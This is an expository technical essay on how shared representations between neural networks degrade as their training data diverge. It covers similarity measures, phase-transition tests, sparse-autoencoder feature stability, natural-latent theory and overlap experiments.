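# Gradual and abrupt loss of shared meaning between models as their training data diverge

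## What it means for two models to share a concept, and to lose it

When a neural network receives a word, a sentence or a photograph, each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers call this list a representation of the input. A list of n numbers also marks a point in a space with n dimensions, called the embedding space, so everything a network has processed can be pictured as a cloud of points. Training determines where the points lie. In a language model, "cat" usually ends up near "dog" and far from "parliament" because the words "cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences.

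Two networks can start from different random values, learn from different data, and still arrange their clouds in much the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a single shared representation of the world as they grow and train on more data. When two clouds agree closely enough, a simple function called a map, usually a rotation, carries one model's vectors into the other's space. With a good map, engineers can build a bilingual dictionary from two collections of text that nobody translated, or feed the output of one network's early layers into another network's later ones.

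All of this depends on the two training sets having something in common. As the sets diverge, the models' agreement might fade gradually, or it might persist for a while and then drop abruptly. Which pattern we see depends a good deal on what we count as agreement, how we measure the distance between the training sets, and how closely we space the measurements.

### Why raw coordinates mislead

Suppose model A places "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "car" at (−0.6, 0.8). Model B has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn, with "cat" at (0, 1), "dog" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "car" at (−0.8, −0.6). The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Within each model, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" is 0.8, and the cosines of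 the other pairs are also the same in both models. Yet the cosine between A's "cat" and B's "cat" is 0. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) points out that such a low score from direct comparison is misleading, because the two representations should count as identical.

Training does not favor any particular orientation of a layer's activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that if the starting weights have no preferred direction, rotating the activations leaves the distribution of training paths unchanged. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. So a sensible comparison of two models ignores rotations, reflections and overall size.

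Researchers disagree more about whether a similarity score should also ignore stretching and shearing. One argument for ignoring them is that the next layer of a network could undo any such distortion without changing the output. Kornblith and colleagues argue against it. They prove that a score which ignores every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test examples, provided the representations have full rank. They also point out that training is itself sensitive to stretching, and that networks trained from different random starts tend to have representations stretched in similar directions. The choice affects which losses of agreement a score can detect. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of several dozen measures, a measure cannot distinguish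 representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores. If new training data stretch one model's space along a single axis, some scores will therefore fall while others stay the same.

### Three readings of "the same concept"

In the strictest sense, two models, A and B, share the concept "cat" if A's vector for "cat" points in the same direction as B's after a single map is applied to A's whole space to align it with B's. This standard is hard to meet because the same map has to work for cats, cars and parliaments.

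On a looser reading, the models share the concept "cat" if it has the same neighbours in both, even if they lie in different regions. The two readings can give different answers. Suppose A and B agree on every distance among animals and every distance among vehicles, but the orientation of the animals relative to the vehicles differs between the models. No single rotation then fits both groups, although every item may keep its neighbours.

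On the remaining reading, the models share the concept "cat" if B's later layers can use A's vector for it. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) separates representational similarity, which is computed from statistics on two sets of embeddings, from functional similarity, which concerns the functions that produce and process those embeddings. The standard test of functional similarity joins two networks through a small trained connector and measures the loss in performance, called the stitching penalty. Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two models' outputs clearly differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference. But similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations, and they may only mean that the test inputs were easy.

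### Putting numbers on agreement

To fit a map one normally needs anchors, pairs of items known to mean the same in both models. Write A's vectors for the anchors as the columns of a matrix X, and B's as the columns of Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the rotation (reflections allowed) that brings X as close as possible to Y, and it has an exact solution, here in the form that Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, use:

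$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert WX - Y\rVert_F = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Dropping the stretch Σ leaves the best rotation. If "cat" is the only anchor in the example above, two maps fit perfectly, the quarter turn and a reflection that wrongly sends "dog" to (0.6, 0.8). Adding "dog" as an anchor removes the ambiguity. Real spaces have hundreds of dimensions and need correspondingly more anchors, and the score should come from pairs not used in the fitting. A linear map that can stretch as well as rotate can fit as many independent anchors as there are dimensions, even if the two spaces are unrelated.

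Cosine similarity after mapping is cos(Wxᵢ, yᵢ) for each item i, or the average over items. Suppose model B's training data change so that its "car" moves to (−1, 0) while "cat" and "dog" stay where they are. The map fitted on "cat" and "dog" still sends A's "car" to (−0.8, −0.6). The cosine between that point and B's "car" is now 0.8, and the average over all three words is 0.93.

Top-1 accuracy asks whether the mapped vector's nearest neighbour in the other space is the right one:

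$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j \cos(Wx_i, y_j) = i\right]$$

Researchers who work on dictionaries call top-1 accuracy precision at 1. Søgaard and colleagues compute it on 1,500 test pairs per language, with a correction for vectors that are near neighbours of many others. In the toy example, all three words still find their counterparts, so top-1 accuracy is 100%. If B also has a fourth word, "bus", at (−0.96, −0.28), its cosine with the mapped "car" is about 0.94, higher than the 0.8 for B's own "car". Accuracy on the three words then drops to 67%, even though nothing about "car" has changed. Because the result depends on how close other words are, a smooth drift can change a match from right to wrong, which is one way the choice of measure can make a gradual change look abrupt.

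Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no map. It compares the pattern of similarities among items in one model with the pattern in the other. The items still have to correspond, because both models must process the same inputs. Here the rows of X and Y are items, with each column shifted to average zero, and the linear version given by Kornblith and colleagues is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

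When each model represents an item as a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. If A gives three items the values −1, 0, 1 and B gives them 2, 0, −2, CKA is 1, because flipping the sign and rescaling don't change it. If B gives them 0, −1, 1 instead, CKA is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

The mutual nearest neighbours score, in the version of Huh and colleagues, takes the k closest items to item i in each model and counts how many are in both sets:

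$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S_A(i)\cap S_B(i)|}{k}$$

If model A's three nearest neighbours of "cat" are dog, kitten and lion, and model B's are dog, kitten and sofa, the overlap score for "cat" is 2/3. Jaccard similarity, a related measure, divides by the number of distinct neighbours and would give 2/4, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. The overlap expected by chance also varies with the number of neighbours and items. With ten neighbours among a thousand items, two unrelated spaces would overlap by about 1%.

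These last two measures can give different results for the same pair of models. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, and the trend grew clearer as they counted fewer neighbours. Their explanation is that CKA weighs every pair of items, including unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact distance may hardly matter. That is a reasonable defence of the change, but it also means we can't tell from a fall in CKA alone whether nearby meanings have separated or distant regions have shifted relative to each other.

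### How far apart are two training sets?

Data divergence has no single scale either. The most literal measure counts shared examples. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) build pairs of datasets in which a proportion α (from 0 to 1) of the examples in every class is shared and the rest is unique to one dataset. At α = 0, the two models share no training images, but both were trained on the same classes, such as cats and trucks, in the same proportions.

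Another experiment varies how many classes the datasets share. Each dataset has K classes, of which αK appear in both, so at α = 0 one model might know only animals and the other only vehicles. Li and colleagues acknowledge a confound, because sharing more classes also means sharing more examples. To avoid this, they made a dataset of images that vary in shape, digit and colour, and gave both models the same images, varying only the labels. The tasks range from one network learning eight shapes while the other learns ten digits, to both learning all 800 combinations. A count of shared examples would not detect this change in task.

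For text, a common choice is a distance between word frequencies. The Jensen-Shannon divergence of two distributions P and Q compares each with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The divergence runs from 0 when two texts use words with identical frequencies to 1 when they have no words in common. For example, if the only words are "dose" and "vote", and medical notes use them in the ratio 9:1 while parliamentary debates use them in the ratio 1:9, the divergence is 0.53. Søgaard and colleagues use it to compare three domains (kinds of text with their own vocabulary and subject matter): parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. For texts in two languages, they first translate the words with a dictionary.

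These quantities vary independently. Two random halves of Wikipedia share no articles, yet their Jensen-Shannon divergence is close to zero. The relabelled images overlap completely, but the tasks differ. Word counts don't capture context, so two corpora could use "cell" equally often even if one is about biology and the other about prisons. A finding that agreement persists on "disjoint data" may therefore be compatible with a finding that it breaks down "across domains".

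### A test for gradual and abrupt

Almost any falling curve of agreement against divergence has a steepest part. That part should count as a step only if a large share of the total change occurs within a small interval of divergence, and that interval shrinks as the problem grows, whether through bigger models, bigger vocabularies or more items to match. The level of divergence at which a step occurs is a threshold. A curve whose slope stays the same at every scale is gradual, even if it looks steep.

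The second condition comes from physics, and *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding it is. Grokking is the delayed onset of generalisation in a network that has already memorised its training examples. The paper argues that a steep curve at one system size is not enough to show that grokking is a phase transition, though people often describe it as one. The experiment used clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round at a prime p. The researchers varied p and, for each p, the fraction of all possible sums in the training set, with 50 runs per setting. They tracked how far the network's representations concentrate in a few directions.

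The change was broad at small p and narrowed around a common fraction of about 0.39 as p grew. Curves of a fluctuation statistic for different p crossed near the same place, and the peak in run-to-run variation kept growing with p, whereas it would have levelled off if the change were smooth. The team then repeated the measurements with larger primes and eleven closely spaced fractions between 0.36 and 0.46. The spread of the crossing estimates fell from 0.057 to 0.019, and the estimated threshold moved to 0.418. These results are much stronger evidence of an abrupt change than one steep curve would be, but they were compared with only one simple model of a smooth change, so they do not exclude every alternative.

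A simpler version measures sharpness by the steepest slope and plots it against network size. In *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025), that slope grows as a power of the number of neurons. The location of the transition also changes with network size, so averaging curves from models of different sizes will make several sharp drops look like one gradual decline.

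Some researchers use a single number instead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives formulas for two measures that Srivastava and colleagues introduced to describe how performance rises with model size. Both divide the total change in score by a typical change between neighbouring points. "Linearity" uses the root mean square of those changes and "breakthroughness" uses the root median square, so one big jump raises breakthroughness. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, discuss four scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90%. Breakthroughness for these scores is 85/10 = 8.5, and linearity is about 2.1. Four evenly spaced scores would give 3 on both measures. When agreement falls, both measures are negative, but their sizes have the same meaning.

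However, a perfectly straight line through 102 points has a breakthroughness of 101, which would exceed the cut-off of 100 that Schaeffer and colleagues used for a score of this kind. The ratio of the two numbers is more informative than comparing either one with a fixed cut-off, but neither can replace measurements at several scales.

A few widely spaced points cannot show whether shared meaning is lost gradually or abruptly. With three corpora, Søgaard and colleagues find that dictionary induction without anchors works for English and Spanish when both texts come from the same domain, but scores close to zero when they don't. The drop is large and important in practice, but the experiment has no conditions between "same domain" and "different domain", so a straight line, a gentle curve and an abrupt step would all fit the results.

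Single runs can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small networks at each model size. Near the critical size, the runs fell into a cluster of failures and a cluster of successes. With only one run per size, the results could seem to jump, even though the probability of success changed smoothly. Experiments on data divergence need repeated runs at each level of divergence for the same reason.

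### Structure, search and usefulness

Suppose a mapped vector no longer finds its counterpart. At least three different things may have gone wrong.

The two models may no longer share the structure itself, in which case they place the same items in different relations and no rotation would line them up. One can test this by fitting the best map on plenty of reliable anchors and scoring it on held-out pairs, or by computing CKA or neighbour overlap on items known to correspond. If agreement is poor even then, the structure has changed.

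The structure may also survive while the search for the map fails. This can happen in unsupervised alignment, which has no anchors and has to find the map from the shapes of the two clouds alone. For English and Greek, the unsupervised method that Søgaard and colleagues tested reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.07%. When they used words spelled identically in both languages as anchors, the same two embedding spaces gave 43%. So the two spaces did share much of their meaning, and the unsupervised method's near-zero score reflects a failure to find it rather than a total loss.

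Finally, even when a map exists and is known, the vectors it produces may not be accurate enough for the task. In the toy example, the mapped "car" has a cosine of 0.8 with its counterpart, which is enough for sorting animals from vehicles but not for a dictionary that also contains "bus". Because the tolerable drift depends on the task, a map between the same two models can stop being useful at different levels of divergence. A map can also stay useful when the geometry of the two spaces differs. If B's space is a stretched copy of A's, CKA falls, but a trained connector can undo the stretch and the later layers may lose nothing.

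### One concept and the average over many

Most published scores are averages over thousands of items, and an average can hide how individual items behave. For example, a hundred concepts might each be fully shared until the training data reach a certain divergence, and then vanish. If the breaking points are spread evenly, the average declines in a nearly straight line. A hundred concepts that all fade slowly together would produce the same line. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the concepts are intact and half are gone, or that every concept is half lost.

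A worked-out theory of this effect exists for learning, but not for the loss of agreement. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks acquire knowledge in discrete chunks, the most frequently used first. In the simplest version, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's loss, or average error, is roughly the sum of the usage frequencies pᵢ of all the chunks it has not yet learned. The model learns each chunk suddenly, but this lowers the sum by only pᵢ, so with many rare chunks the overall curve looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets and found tentative support in large language models. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues more recently split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs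 that the average had concealed. The same paper cautions that a sudden change on one task may be several partial changes that happen to coincide, which applies here too.

Most of the measures above make it easy to check whether concepts are fading gradually or dropping out one by one. Cosine after mapping and neighbour overlap both produce one score per item before averaging, and Klabunde and colleagues suggest looking at the whole distribution of scores. The distribution shifts down as a whole if concepts are fading, but splits into a group near the top and a growing group near the bottom if they are dropping out one by one. The average falls abruptly only if many concepts fail at about the same divergence, which is most likely when they all depend on one thing, such as a single map.

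## How far models differ when their training data are the same

Two networks with the same architecture and training examples usually still end up different. Training starts from random weights and normally shuffles the examples, and a number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two models that differ only in their seeds rarely agree perfectly, so any loss of agreement from diverging data has to be measured from the level they reach.

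### Retrained networks

According to Kornblith and colleagues, early comparisons suggested that networks trained from different starting weights have little in common in their middle layers. In 2015, Li, Yosinski and colleagues tried to pair the neurons of one network with those of another by how closely their activity correlated. In 2018, Wang and colleagues looked for a group of neurons in each network such that linear combinations of one group reproduce the other. The largest groups they found in the middle layers were very small.

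Kornblith and colleagues showed that how similar two networks appear depends heavily on the score used to compare them. They trained ten image classifiers of identical design, each from new random weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For every layer of one network, they used each score to find the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA picked that layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the average canonical correlation, which is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, only 1.4%. On Transformers, the architecture of most language models, all the scores did reasonably well.

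CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it can still be high when two networks share only part of their representations. The last hidden layer of these classifiers has 64 units, but two networks shared only about ten dimensions of it, which is also the number of classes. The shared part was roughly what the task required, and the networks were much less similar in the rest.

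The similarity between models trained on the same data also depends on their architecture. When Kornblith and colleagues made the layers wider, CKA between retrained networks approached 1, and did so at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones. A CKA of 0.8 between models trained on different data could therefore reflect a loss in wide networks but not in narrow ones.

### Features that recur and features that don't

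CKA gives one number for a whole layer. Researchers who want to know which concepts a layer contains often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i e_i, \quad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Here b is a constant vector, and each direction eᵢ is called a feature. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. If these features were the model's own basic concepts, a second autoencoder trained with a different random seed should find them again.

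In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it into the reconstruction. For each kind of vector, they computed the one-to-one pairing of features between the two autoencoders with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

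Only 42% of the features passed, and for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, only 30% of 131,000 did. Adding more runs matched more features, but slowly. With nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them were still missing from the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so one can't dismiss them all as noise.

The language model underneath never changed in these experiments. By this count, Pythia 160M agrees with itself on 42% of its features.

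Earlier work found much more stability. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds, even though the seed also determined which data samples the autoencoder saw. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies, some of which found over 90% of features shared, used smaller dictionaries and a different activation function. In their own tests, overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features, and rose with longer training.

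In a much larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They then computed how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95. They compared only the vectors that write features back and required a cosine of at least 0.7, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10%, the unstable features, reappeared in at most 5%. The remaining 38% or so fell in between. With ten times the usual amount of training, the unstable group shrank only to about 8%.

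The unstable features tend to fire rarely, on fragments of words or punctuation, while stable features more often correspond to phrases and broader meanings. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Deleting stable features harmed its next-word predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

As a group, the unstable features occupy a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and this subspace closely matches across runs with different seeds. The runs differ in the axes they use within it. The team reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This mechanism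 is enough to produce low overlap without any loss of shared structure, though the paper doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

The choice of autoencoder shifts the numbers as well. An older type left only 0.3% of GPT-2's features unstable, at the price of a worse reconstruction, which captured 83% of the variance in the activations compared with 89%. So a feature count is partly a measurement of the instrument. If s is the score of two models trained on different data, s₀ the score of two models trained on the same data and c the score expected by chance, the share of agreement that survives is

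$$\frac{s - c}{s_0 - c}$$

If two models trained on the same data share 42% of their features, two trained on different data share 38%, and chance overlap is near zero, then the different-data pair has about 90% of the same-data pair's overlap. A proper baseline for this comparison would retrain the language model as well as the autoencoder, which neither of these feature studies did.

### Nearly equal outputs, different representations

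Measurements can show how similar retrained networks tend to be, but not whether similarity is guaranteed. Two models that learn the same data well must give nearly the same outputs, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this does not guarantee similar representations.

They consider models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), the embedding, and have another vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible output y. The probability of an output depends on the dot product of the two:

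$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}$$

This form covers ordinary classifiers, where y is a class, and language models such as GPT-2, where y is the next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix and every unembedding by the inverse transpose leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the outputs can determine the representation at best up to an invertible linear map. Earlier work showed that if two models give exactly equal probabilities for every input and output, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map takes one model's embeddings to the other's.

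Real models never match exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues asked what happens when they nearly match. They started with the standard measure of the gap between two distributions, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

KL divergence is zero only if the distributions are equal. Each term is weighted by p(y|x), so differences on outputs with very low p(y|x) add little.

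In a small example of their construction, model A places the unembeddings of cat, dog, truck and ship in that order, evenly spaced around a circle of radius ρ centred at the origin. It gives each photograph an embedding of length 1 in the direction of the correct class. Model B does the same but with dog and truck swapped. Cat and truck are opposite each other in A, so any linear map must send them to opposite points, but in B they are at right angles. Therefore no linear map can relate the two models, and no linear connector could feed A's embeddings into B's output layer without misclassifying some of the photographs.

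With ρ = 3, both models give a photograph of a cat a 91% probability of being a cat. They differ only on the less likely labels. A gives dog 4.5% and truck 0.2%, and B gives the reverse. The KL divergence between their outputs is 0.13. With ρ = 10, both give cat 99.99% and the divergence falls to 0.0005, but the embeddings haven't changed. Increasing ρ can therefore bring the outputs arbitrarily close together while the representations stay just as different.

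Nielsen and colleagues prove this in general, provided there are more outputs than dimensions. When they simulated such a pair and raised ρ from 3 to 18, KL fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the embeddings stayed around 0.001. They also show that two models can both score arbitrarily close to perfect on the training data while their representations are far from linearly related.

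Something similar happens in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, limiting its embeddings to two dimensions so they could be plotted. Photographs of each class formed a cluster, and some pairs of classes, such as trucks and cars, were neighbours in every run. But in one run the truck cluster lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. These two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

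This is weaker evidence than the theorem. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal, and two dimensions leave little room for ten classes. In nine dimensions, all ten clusters could be equally far from one another, and swapping two of them would amount to a reflection. Language models have too few dimensions for this. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has far fewer dimensions, so the theorem applies to models of its kind.

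### A stricter distance

In the example with ρ = 10, A and B disagree enormously about the probability that the cat is a dog. A's value is about e⁻¹⁰ and B's about e⁻²⁰. KL hardly registers the difference because both are tiny, but the logarithms, −10 and −20, are far apart. Nielsen and colleagues therefore built a distance from log probabilities. Its main ingredient is

$$\max_y\ \mathrm{sd}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]$$

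For each output y, the distance uses the difference between the two models' scaled log probabilities. Each model's log probability for y is divided by ψ, which measures how much that log probability varies across inputs relative to a reference output. The standard deviation (sd) of the difference over inputs is zero if the scaled log probabilities differ only by a constant. The full distance also compares the models across outputs for each input, adds small terms for differences in ψ, and takes the largest value overall.

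Closeness in this distance does limit how different the representations can be. If the distance is at most ε and the embeddings have M dimensions, then

$$d_{\mathrm{SVD}} \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here d_SVD is a dissimilarity between 0 and 1, computed after a linear change of coordinates that depends on each model's unembeddings. As ε goes to zero, so does the dissimilarity, and it can't jump on the way.

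In practice the bound is very loose. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound restricts it only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 in two dimensions and about 0.0007 in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. For the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ε was about 1.55, so the bound of 6.2 ruled nothing out. Because the distance takes a maximum, disagreement over a single rare output can also make it large. The theory covers only the last layer's embeddings and the unembeddings, whereas much of the evidence on shared meaning comes from earlier layers.

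The two quantities seem to be correlated even where the bound is useless. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane, using twenty seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units. Wider networks were closer to each other under the new distance and had more similar representations, with less variation between pairs. This fits the effect of width that Kornblith and colleagues found using CKA.

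### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Another line of theory puts conditions on the concepts instead of on the outputs. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observations. A latent is a quantity in such a model that explains the observations but is not directly observed, such as the temperature of a gas. Alice and Bob may use entirely different latents, and Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latents are functions of Bob's, whichever ones he uses.

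A latent mediates between two observations, X₁ and X₂, if they are independent once its value is known, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. It is redundant if either observation alone is enough to determine it. For example, X₁ and X₂ might be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Temperature then meets both conditions, at least approximately, because it can be determined from either portion and, once it is known, the state of one portion gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural.

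Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latents mediate. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that each observation alone reveals it. If hers is redundant, the two observations share the information in it, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share because it mediates. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so a latent that is guaranteed to be a function of his must be a function of each observation alone.

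The result also holds approximately. Write H(Λ_A | Λ_B) for the entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's, the average number of bits of uncertainty that remain about hers once one knows his. If Bob's latent mediates to within ε_med bits, and each observation determines Alice's latent to within ε_red bits, then

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{red}}$$

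Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any flips. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The two majorities nearly always match unless the coin is almost fair, and knowing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

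The error grows at most in proportion to how far the conditions fail, as a gradual start to the loss of shared meaning would require. The approximation matters because exact natural latents hardly ever exist. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls them "measure-zero objects", meaning that almost any small change to the probabilities destroys them. The theorem shows that some function maps Bob's latent to Alice's, but that function need not be linear, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

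### When predictions agree only roughly

The error bound allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but it still assumes that Alice and Bob predict the observations identically. Different training data would break this assumption. Wentworth and Lorell had already examined what happens without it in a 2024 post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

In one example, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each leaves a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, that the other is right. The natural latent is the whole million-bit message for Alice and empty for Bob, and both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction,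 yet their latents differ by a million bits. With a longer message, the mismatch can be arbitrarily large relative to the divergence.

So no bound that keeps the difference between latents proportional to the KL divergence, as was hoped, can hold in general. But the agents in the example disagree strongly, so it doesn't show that concepts can vanish between agents who nearly agree. A single use of the channel would almost certainly settle which agent is right, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their predictions is about as large as possible. A commenter on the post doubted that two slightly different training sets would ever differ in this way, which seems fair.

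Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial fix. A standard method builds a natural latent by redrawing each observation at random given the others. If Alice and Bob both use this method, their latents still differ by about a million bits, but what any given value implies about the observations differs by only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a similar bound for all distributions, but it worsens as the number of variables grows, and they call it mediocre.

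As with Nielsen and colleagues' theorem, the choice of distance matters. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that redrawing approximately preserves redundancy, with errors measured in KL, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) then proved a version with that divergence, in which no error after redrawing exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. However, that result applies to a single agent's distribution, not to two agents whose predictions differ. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, its authors acknowledge that their theorems aren't always robust when agreement on the observations is only approximate. They also warn against applying any of this directly to large language models.

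### Whether the loss has to start smoothly

A small change in the training data causes only a small change in the representations if it shifts the model's predictions only slightly and if a slight shift in predictions moves the representations only slightly. None of these theorems covers the first condition, which concerns how predictions respond to data. Nielsen and colleagues start from the output distributions, and Wentworth and Lorell start from agents whose predictions already match.

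Whether similar predictions guarantee similar representations depends on the distance used to compare the predictions. Under KL divergence there is a break at zero, because exactly equal outputs force a linear relation between the embeddings, while outputs that differ by an arbitrarily small amount don't. This matters for real networks because standard training minimises cross-entropy, which is the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant. Training can therefore make this divergence small without making the representations similar. Under the stricter distance there is no break, so shared meaning would have to start declining gradually if that distance changed gradually with the data. Nobody has proved that it does.

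Theory therefore doesn't establish whether shared meaning is lost gradually or abruptly as training data begin to diverge. The constructed pairs are worst cases, and the experiments with wider networks suggest that training tends to avoid them. A gradual loss seems likely at first for wide networks, but this judgement is based on measurements, mostly of small image classifiers.

The swapped truck clusters are a further reason to repeat runs in experiments that vary the overlap between training sets. The swap occurred between two runs on identical data. If an experiment trained only one pair of models at 90% overlap, a similar swap would look like an effect of the 10% they don't share. The repeats need to include several pairs at full overlap, and the spread of their results matters as much as the average.

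## Experiments that vary the overlap between two training sets

Researchers can build two datasets that overlap by a chosen amount, train a model on each, and measure how much the models agree. The results depend heavily on whether the datasets share individual examples, whole classes or only the tasks that the models learn.

### Shared examples

Li and colleagues ran the broadest experiment of this kind. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier; a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images; and nanoGPT, a small language model. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. The language models were trained on Shakespeare or TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The team cut the text into 80 equal blocks and divided them between the two training sets in each pair. Both models in a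 pair had the same architecture and the same amount of data. The team varied the proportion of shared examples from 0 to 1 and repeated the comparisons with ten random seeds for images and six for text.

CKA rose roughly linearly with the proportion of shared examples, both on test data like the training data and on unfamiliar data, such as photographs of house numbers, although scores on the unfamiliar data were lower. A few autoencoder results did not fit this pattern, which Li and colleagues attribute to that model's small capacity. Agreement therefore declines gradually as overlap decreases, with no steep section that might become an abrupt drop in larger models.

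The main limit of this experiment is that both sets of images come from one distribution, even at zero overlap. The truck images in one set, for example, differ from those in the other only through random sampling, and that difference should matter less as both sets grow. The experiment therefore measures how much agreement between the models depends on seeing the same examples, but it can't show what happens when they learn from different kinds of data.

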